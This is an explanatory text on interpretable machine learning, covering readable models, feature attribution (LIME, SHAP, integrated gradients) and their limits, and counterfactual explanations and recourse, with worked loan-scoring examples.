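Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from that project. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The additive model had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

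Developers can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting a term does not bias the predictions overall, because each term's curve averages 0. If developers redraw the term, doctors have to supply the new value from their own knowledge. Developers cannot work out from the records how high it should be, because so few of the asthmatic patients went without intensive care.

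Accuracy tests had not revealed the problem because the test patients had received the same care, so learning the pattern improved a model's score. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

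### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read, not on black boxes with explanations added afterward. One reason Rudin gives is that such an explanation must misdescribe the original model somewhere. Rudin adds that even a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful. For one image classifier, the highlighted picture given as evidence that a photograph showed a husky was nearly the same as the one given as evidence that it showed a flute.

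Black-box models are also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to account for the seriousness of the charge themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they would if they could see the inputs. Long questionnaires also make errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

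Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Companies have little reason to do either voluntarily, because customers won't pay for each use of a three-line rule list.

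Rudin argues that readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes on tabular data with meaningful inputs, and calls the common belief that they are less accurate a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The readable ones let engineers spot faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions by much more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation won a prize, and the black boxes were no more accurate.

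### Why many good models make a simple one likelier

Rudin's theoretical argument rests on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f in a chosen class for which

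L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

where L is the error on the training data and θ is the extra error the developer will tolerate.

Suppose a complicated curve predicts repayment well. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably also contains nearby curves, some of which will be smoother and simpler. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise makes the set large. Whether someone repays depends partly on illness, job loss and luck, which aren't recorded on application forms. Fine detail in a model then does little to improve its predictions, so many different models are about equally accurate. A complex model can gain a lot from detail when there is little noise, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph.

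By this argument, a simple, accurate model is more likely to exist, but it is not guaranteed. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first as an easy check. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

When many models are equally accurate, they can disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If the loan formula and the points table were equally accurate overall, whether the applicant earning 60,000 euros got a loan would depend on which one the lender happened to adopt. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured this on the COMPAS data in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. One model within 1% of the best model's accuracy gave a different prediction from the best model for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that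 margin disagreed with the best. In data on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people had conflicting predictions.

An interpretable model does not remove this arbitrariness. The applicant can see exactly why the points table led to a refusal, but not that an equally good model would have led to approval, which might be a reason to challenge the decision.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

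Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Newer results are less favourable to readable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuing comparison of methods on 51 datasets that they selected by hand from 1,053. They rate the methods with Elo scores. A method that leads another by 400 points is expected to beat it on about 91% of datasets. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

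Elo shows how often a method wins but not by how much, so the last column of the table below gives the percentage by which the best method's error is lower on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this measure. The figures come from the October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models.

| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is |
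|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| XGBoost (many combined trees), tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | 1,957 | 4% |

By these ratings, the EBM should beat a linear model on about 83% of datasets and lose to XGBoost on about 66%. That fits Rudin's view that additive models are far more capable than linear models and come close to the black boxes of the 2010s. But Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, should beat the EBM on nearly 99%. It is a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems. The leaderboard suggests that they now have, at least on tables with up to 250,000 training rows.

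Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. If error is 1 minus the area under the curve, a 21% reduction would raise a score of 0.80 to about 0.84. A hospital might value that gain highly, while a lender might prefer a model its staff can check.

The gap also varies greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942, though a decision tree reached 0.844. A deployer therefore has to test several readable models on its own data, much as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

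There is also no reliable way to choose among the readable models in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were clearly among the best at predicting quantities, such as prices. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as repayment, EBMs had only a slight lead, the results of most other methods overlapped, and dataset characteristics did not indicate which method would do best.

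### Where readable models fail

All three families need inputs that mean something on their own. A single pixel does not, so a short list of pixels would explain nothing about a photograph. Free text has a similar problem, because a table that gives points for individual words cannot distinguish "history of fraud" from "no history of fraud".

For images, Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. Such a network might label a bird a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. So far these networks have been about as accurate as the black-box models they are based on. People can see which parts a network matched, but the network also learned how to measure similarity, and that measure is harder to read than a points table.

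A model can be too large for people to read even when every input has a name. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as the best black box they tried, but it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, the researchers showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. A doctor can check a prediction that way, but a harmful pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among the other terms.

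Single curves can be hard to read too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the shapes in EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot compare them with what they know. Models that restricted each pair of inputs to a simple shape were nearly as accurate as the unrestricted models on six datasets.

Finally, a clearly labelled input may stand in for something else. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea value of 0 often meant that nobody had measured it, and the model assigned these patients a lower risk. Doctors had probably not ordered the test for people who looked healthy, so the input partly recorded a doctor's impression. If the hospital began testing everyone, that information would disappear. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable additive model, warns that its rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement and that users should not treat them as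 causes. Readers cannot recognise such an input from the model alone, because they have to know how people collected the data.

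## Measuring how much each input counted

A deployer may keep a model that nobody can read, perhaps because a large neural network predicts better on its data. The deployer can still calculate how much each input counted towards a particular decision. The result, called a feature attribution, is a list with one number for each input. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are three widely used methods for this. They measure different things, so their lists can differ even when none contains a mistake.

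### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs only a model's outputs, so it works on models of any kind. The software explains a single prediction in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
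3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a small linear model to the weighted results, using only a few inputs.

The coefficients of the small model are the explanation. If f is the original model and g the small one, the fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all copies z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ determines how quickly the weight falls. Whoever runs LIME has to choose σ, and so decides what counts as nearby.

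Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, the explanation listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism". A developer who saw only the accuracy would probably have trusted the program.

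The method has limits, which its inventors acknowledged. If a model's output curves sharply even close to the original input, no linear model can describe it faithfully, though developers can measure how well g fits the copies. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same case give different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

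If LIME altered the three figures in the loan example directly, it would recover the formula's own coefficients: 0.05 for income, −4 for debt ratio and −0.8 for late payments. Debt ratio has the largest coefficient only because a one-unit increase means going from having no debts to spending all one's income on them. The coefficients do not show how much this applicant's debts lowered the score.

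### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to a model's score. They come from game theory, where they divide what a team has earned among its members. Lundberg and Lee built the SHAP method on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between an applicant's score and a typical score.

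The calculation starts from the average applicant, whose score is 0.1, and replaces the average figures with the refused applicant's, one at a time. Changing income from 50 to 40 lowers the score to −0.4. Raising the debt ratio to 0.4 lowers it to −0.8, and the late payment lowers it to −1.4. The order of the changes makes no difference here because the formula only adds its terms.

The order in which the inputs change does matter for the predicted chance of repaying. Changing income lowers the chance by 12.4 percentage points (from 52.5% to 40.1%) if income changes first, but by only 9.1 points (from 28.9% to 19.8%) if it changes last. An input's Shapley value is the average drop it causes over all six orders, which is 10.9 points for income, 8.7 for debt ratio and 13.1 for late payments. These add up to the total drop of 32.7 points.

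For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output expected when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties together:

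- **Local accuracy:** the contributions add up to the model's actual output, counting from the starting value.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its value does not fall.

The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so 3 inputs have 8 sets, 20 have about a million, and 30 have more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing the values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. SHAP software therefore samples some of the sets. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients converge on the Shapley values. Another version, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to speed up the calculation.

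SHAP also has to approximate what it means not to know an input, because most models cannot run with one missing. The software usually fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the results. For a linear score with independent inputs, neither approximation is necessary. Each Shapley value is the coefficient times the distance from the average:

- income: 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5
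- debt ratio: −4 × (0.4 − 0.3) = −0.4
- late payments: −0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.6

These are also the shortfalls that an American lender could use to find its reasons for refusal under the commentary on Regulation B.

### Choosing whom to compare with

The average of all applicants is one possible starting point, so the next table compares the same refused applicant with two other invented groups. Approved applicants have an average income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.25 and no late payments. Young applicants have an average income of 32, a debt ratio of 0.35 and 0.5 late payments.

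| Reference group | Group's score | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Approved applicants | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Young applicants | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Every row is correct. Income is the second most important reason for the refusal in the first row and the most important in the second, but it counts in the applicant's favour in the third. A list of Shapley values is therefore incomplete without the reference group, and a lender could choose the group that makes an embarrassing input seem unimportant.

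When inputs are correlated, it also matters which people the replacement values are drawn from. Suppose the software needs to fill in a debt ratio for someone on a high income. It can draw one from all applicants, which may produce implausible combinations of income and debt, or only from applicants with similar incomes. The second approach can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths from four facts about a person, leaving out body mass index. When they drew values from similar people, body mass index still received credit because it was correlated with facts that the model did use.

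Sundararajan and Najmi concluded in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that such choices lead to very different results and make the uniqueness proof meaningless in practice. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is right for a different question. They trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub, then reset hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked inputs to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a cancer drug, the version that respects correlations found more of the 40.

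The loan result is almost guaranteed mathematically, because for a linear model the first version ranks inputs by how much resetting them to the average changes the score. But the underlying point still holds, since an applicant wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist wants to know about the disease.

### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, developers often use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A gradient can mislead because it describes only the effect of small changes to a case. Suppose income above 100,000 euros doesn't raise a loan applicant's score any further. For an applicant earning 120,000 euros, the gradient for income is 0, although the high income may be why the lender approved the loan.

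Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dealt with this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Like Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the network's outputs at those two points. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas trying every order of the inputs would be impossible for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 inputs.

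The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference group. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an input for which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image. With a black baseline, however, x_i − b_i is 0 for every black pixel, so the method can never give credit to a black object. If every input in the loan baseline is zero, the starting score is −1 and the values are +2 for income, −1.6 for debt ratio and −0.8 for late payments. Income is now the applicant's greatest strength because the comparison is with someone who earns nothing.

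Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when they use the same baseline. A lender might offer the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. Both limits are 0 at the baseline, and the applicant's are 1 for income and 3 for collateral. Integrated gradients give income all the credit for the offer of 1, because the income limit is the smaller one along the whole straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values. Shapley values give each limit half the credit, because raising either one alone leaves the offer at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

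They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of axioms. Such a proof can show that only one method has certain properties, but not that these are the properties an applicant or an inspector needs.

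### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which are attributions for images, depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

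Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, both passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original almost immediately, a change that someone looking at the picture could easily have missed.

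These tests show that a convincing appearance is poor evidence that a map is faithful to the model. They covered only gradient-based maps, so they are not evidence against LIME or SHAP. Defenders of the failed methods have also challenged the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

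Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score very well on randomisation tests, because one noisy map does not resemble another. A faithful map, on the other hand, could score badly. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay unimportant when only the layers above are randomised. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than plain or integrated gradients. A randomisation test can therefore give reason to suspect a method that fails it, but passing the test proves little.

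*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines several measures that rely on covering up inputs, and how they conflict. Sufficiency is whether the inputs that an explanation names are enough to preserve the output, and comprehensiveness is how far the output changes without them. If an explanation names late payments as the reason for the loan refusal, it does well on sufficiency, because setting the other two facts to average gives a score of −0.5, which is still a refusal. The same explanation does poorly on comprehensiveness, because setting only late payments to average gives −0.8, which is also a refusal.

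### Misleading models and conflicting lists

LIME and Kernel SHAP test a model on invented people, many of whom look unlike any real applicant. A dishonest lender could build a system that recognises these invented applicants and applies a harmless rule to them, while judging real applicants by their nationality. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) cites earlier research showing that both methods can be manipulated. This does not make attributions wrong for honestly built models, but a regulator cannot accept a list that shows no reliance on a forbidden fact as proof that the lender ignores it.

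Even honest users can get conflicting lists from different methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they worked with the same patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost unrelated when compared pixel by pixel (0.001).

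In 86% of responses, practitioners said they resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of it to methods that compute different quantities, much as the loan formula gives −4 for debt ratio in one list and −0.4 in another. They argue that no attribution is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. On their account, conflicting methods can all be right, but practitioners must still decide which quantity they need. Agreement between methods helps only a little. *XALIGN* (2026) found that several methods gave similar patterns for loan duration and amount in German credit data. It treats this as a sign that the patterns do not come from one technique's quirks, but not as proof that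 they are correct.

A single method can also rank the inputs differently when a developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and also rank every pair of inputs. In the paper's credit example, income and debt ratio are strongly correlated, and each can come out as the main factor in about half of 20 retrained models. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets tested. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but equally informative inputs then come out tied.

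Caraker and colleagues conclude that a refusal notice based on such a ranking is a coin flip, but the arbitrary step seems to be the choice of model, as in other cases of predictive multiplicity. Only one of the 20 models produced the refusal, and a ranking that is faithful to that model gives the actual reasons for it. The instability is a serious problem, however, for a scientist who wants to know which factor really predicts default.

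### The impossibility theorem

A Shapley value of −0.5 for income compares the applicant's income with other people's. The applicant may instead want to know whether earning slightly more would help. In the loan formula, the Shapley value also shows this, because the score changes linearly with income. In a neural network, the score could be lower at 40,000 euros than at the average income and still fall further between 40,000 and 45,000.

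*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions can be useless for this purpose. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's value depends only on that input's own curve.

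Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether the output rises or falls as an input increases near a particular case. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling model and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the attribution can do better.

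The proof relies on the comparison with distant cases. If one model's score rises with income near 40,000 euros and another's falls, changing each model only at incomes far from 40,000 can shift its average output until income receives any chosen value, say −0.5, in both. The applicant then sees the same number whichever model the lender uses.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to take such shapes, which neural networks usually are and linear models are not. It also concerns the worst case, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained models. They trained 10 neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and sampled 20 cases. For each case, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the input affected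 it at all.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which describe a model's behaviour only near a given case, did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness inside a language model, where SHAP and integrated gradients identified moderately well which features mattered but gave almost no indication of the direction of their effect.

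The theorem refutes the common practice of reading a positive Shapley value as advice to increase an input, or a value of 0 as proof that the model ignores it. Shapley values can still be used to divide up a score. They correctly describe how an applicant differs from a reference group, which may be enough for a notice of reasons. The theorem is also consistent with the LendingClub experiment, in which Chen and colleagues used a linear model.

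Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A lender can run its model with incomes of 41,000, 45,000 and 50,000 and compare the outputs. Counterfactual explanations come from such trials. An inspector would need about 20,000 runs to have a better than 90% chance of detecting a model's response to a 10-pixel watermark, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

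### Scores against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods against the AI Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They first worked out which properties each article of the Act requires in an explanation. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be faithful, stable and short. They then gave each method 1 to 5 points for every property and combined the points into a score between 0 and 1.

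SHAP had the highest overall score for all three groups of duties, with 0.80 for explanations to affected people, 0.84 for instructions and human oversight, and 0.76 for technical documentation. LIME got at most 3 points for any property, and only 1 each for stability and resistance to manipulation.

The points are expert opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers changed every one after consulting the literature. Sovrano and colleagues say that the points are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and that a high score does not prove compliance.

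SHAP's full marks for having no false negatives are hard to reconcile with the impossibility theorem. The rating means that SHAP leaves out only inputs that are irrelevant to the output, but an applicant who earns exactly the average gets a Shapley value of 0 for income, even though every extra thousand euros would raise the score. The rating also applies to exact Shapley values, which most software only approximates. The study makes a reasonable case for preferring SHAP to LIME, but a much weaker one that SHAP gives people what they are entitled to under Article 86.

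### The case for giving up post hoc explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), written by nearly fifty researchers from universities and technology companies, argues that trying to explain black boxes to their users is paradoxical and that reforming the effort may only add to the confusion. Its argument, which is close to Rudin's, is that any explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The paper excludes interpretable models from this criticism and accepts that post hoc tools can help developers find faults.

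They propose four replacements:

- experts who check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance
- firmer scientific foundations for what anyone can know from an AI system
- systems designed for particular groups of users
- technical analysis of models that makes no claim to explain the world outside them

Their dilemma applies well to LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one, but less well to Shapley values, which do not imitate the model and can answer a narrow question exactly. Shapley values do harm when people treat that answer as the answer to a different question.

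Certification, the most practical of the proposals, resembles London's argument for relying on evidence of accuracy and has the same weakness. It would not have told CK, the customer the Austrian credit agency rated badly, which of her data counted against her.

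## Showing what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states which different facts would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one to everybody who receives an automated decision, favourable or not. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. The bank can find this figure by running its model on altered inputs, so it does not have to explain how the model calculates its decision.

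Counterfactual explanations were originally meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. Most later research has focused on helping people get a better decision. Two papers from 2026 argue that counterfactuals do much less for people who want to contest one.

### Finding the nearest approval

The search starts from a person's actual inputs x and looks for altered inputs x′ that solve

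min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the score the person needs, and d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. The first term penalises missing the needed score, and the second penalises large changes. In practice, the software finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough. With a neural network, it can use the same kind of optimiser that trained the network, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the inputs. Searches from different random starting points may end at different answers, and a bank could offer several of them.

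For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values for input k from the median. Dividing by it puts euros and ratios on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, not squares, tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The refused applicant in the loan example has a score of −1.4 and needs 0.

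| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 68 | 0 | Approve |
| Debt ratio from 0.4 to 0.05 | 0 | Approve |
| Late payments from 1 to 0 | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Late payments from 1 to 0 and income from 40 to 52 | 0 | Approve |

Which approval is nearest depends on the units. Suppose the lender counts 10,000 euros of income, 0.1 of debt ratio and one late payment as one unit each. The combined change is then nearest, at 2.2 units, compared with 2.8 for income alone and 3.5 for debt ratio alone. If a late payment counts as two units, the combined change is 3.2 units away and income alone is nearest. Most applicants have no late payments, which makes the median absolute deviation 0, so the suggested formula can't set the weight of a late payment and the lender has to choose it.

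Wachter and colleagues saw how much the choice matters when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distances, one student's earlier grade average would have had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4. The search also produced values such as 0.3 and −1 for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. Rescaling the inputs fixed the first problem, and allowing only 0 or 1 for race fixed the second.

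### Advice that people can follow

Recourse means steps that a person can take to get a better decision in future, accepting the present one as correct. A counterfactual that tells someone to be three years younger offers none. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, set out the usual form of the problem, which is to find the change δ that minimises

cost(δ), provided that the model approves x + δ, x + δ is plausible, and δ is feasible

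A change is plausible if the result resembles a real person, and feasible if the applicant could make it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples of limits on changes: age cannot change at will, the number of late payments must be a whole number, nobody can both own and rent the same home, and an applicant whose account history gets longer also gets older.

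In the loan example, late payments had the largest attribution when the applicant was compared with the average applicant, but changing them could not reverse the refusal. Their number could fall only by one, which was not enough, and nobody can undo a payment that really was late. The applicant therefore has to earn more or owe less. Income and debt ratio had smaller attributions, but changing either one alone could reverse the refusal. An attribution depends on how far the applicant is from a reference group, whereas reversing a decision depends on how far an input can still move and how strongly the score responds.

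Cheon and colleagues measured how often this happens in credit data. On 5,842 records from FICO, a logistic regression refused 56.1% of people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one input, 36.8% only by changing several at once, and 22.2% could not have reversed it at all. The researchers then used LIME and SHAP to list the four most important inputs for each refused person, as an American lender might in a refusal notice. LIME's lists included an input that could have reversed the decision alone for only 7.3% of people, and SHAP's for 22.7%. A perfect method would have managed 41.0%. Even that would have failed the other 59%, so part of the problem is the practice of listing single inputs.

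A list of inputs also leaves out how far to change them and in which direction. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and a model made of many decision trees would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. The same model would have approved another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, only if their income fell by at least 581.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to an input that would reverse the decision. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who has three existing loans and no guarantor. If it would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, the number of loans scores 2/3. If finding a guarantor always leads to approval, that input scores 1. When no change can help, they suggest giving the person no list of inputs and alerting developers or regulators instead. Withholding the list avoids false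 hope, but someone who wants to contest the refusal still needs the reasons for it.

### Inputs that change together

The advice to raise income to 68,000 euros is right only if the debt ratio stays at 0.4. But this applicant pays 16,000 euros a year on debts. If the payments stay the same while income rises, the ratio falls, and the applicant qualifies at just over 58,000 euros. The counterfactual describes the model correctly, but the income it gives is about 10,000 euros higher than this applicant needs.

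Other links between inputs come from how people behave. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 would need a salary of $100,000 if the balance stayed the same. If people save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 is enough, because it adds $3,000 to the balance. Links between inputs can also make the advice fail. Moving a rice paddy uphill to increase the yield also makes the paddy colder, so the farmer may gain nothing.

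Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, advice taken directly from a counterfactual is certain to work only if the inputs a person changes do not affect any others. They would instead look for the action that takes the least effort and whose effects on all the inputs together lead to approval. Calculating those effects requires a complete causal model of the inputs with no hidden common causes, which few lenders could supply. Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out partly because such models are hard to build. They also had in mind someone checking a file for mistakes, who can reasonably treat the entries as independent because a clerk who mistypes an applicant's income does not alter the number of late payments.

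### When the lender retrains its model

The nearest approved case lies at the threshold, so a small change in the model can turn it into a refusal. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 68,000 euros with a debt ratio of 0.4, but by then the lender has retrained its model, which now adds 0.045 points per thousand euros of income instead of 0.05. The applicant's score is then −0.34, and the lender refuses again.

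Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a method called ROAR that prepares for the worst of a range of possible models. It looks for inputs x″ that solve

min over x″, max over δ: loss(f_(w+δ)(x″), approval) + λ × cost(x, x″)

where w stands for the model's present coefficients and δ for any change to them within a set limit. The loss is large when the changed model would refuse. If the income coefficient might fall to 0.045 and nothing else might change, safe advice for the applicant would be an income of about 75,600 euros. On lending and education data, ROAR's recommendations survived real changes in the data far more often than those of earlier methods.

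The extra safety can require much larger changes from the person. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR's recommendations changed at least half of the inputs when the model was linear, and could be up to 30 times as far from the person's present situation as those of the paper's own method. With a neural network, the average recommendation could be too far away for anyone to follow, further than the two most different people in the data were from each other.

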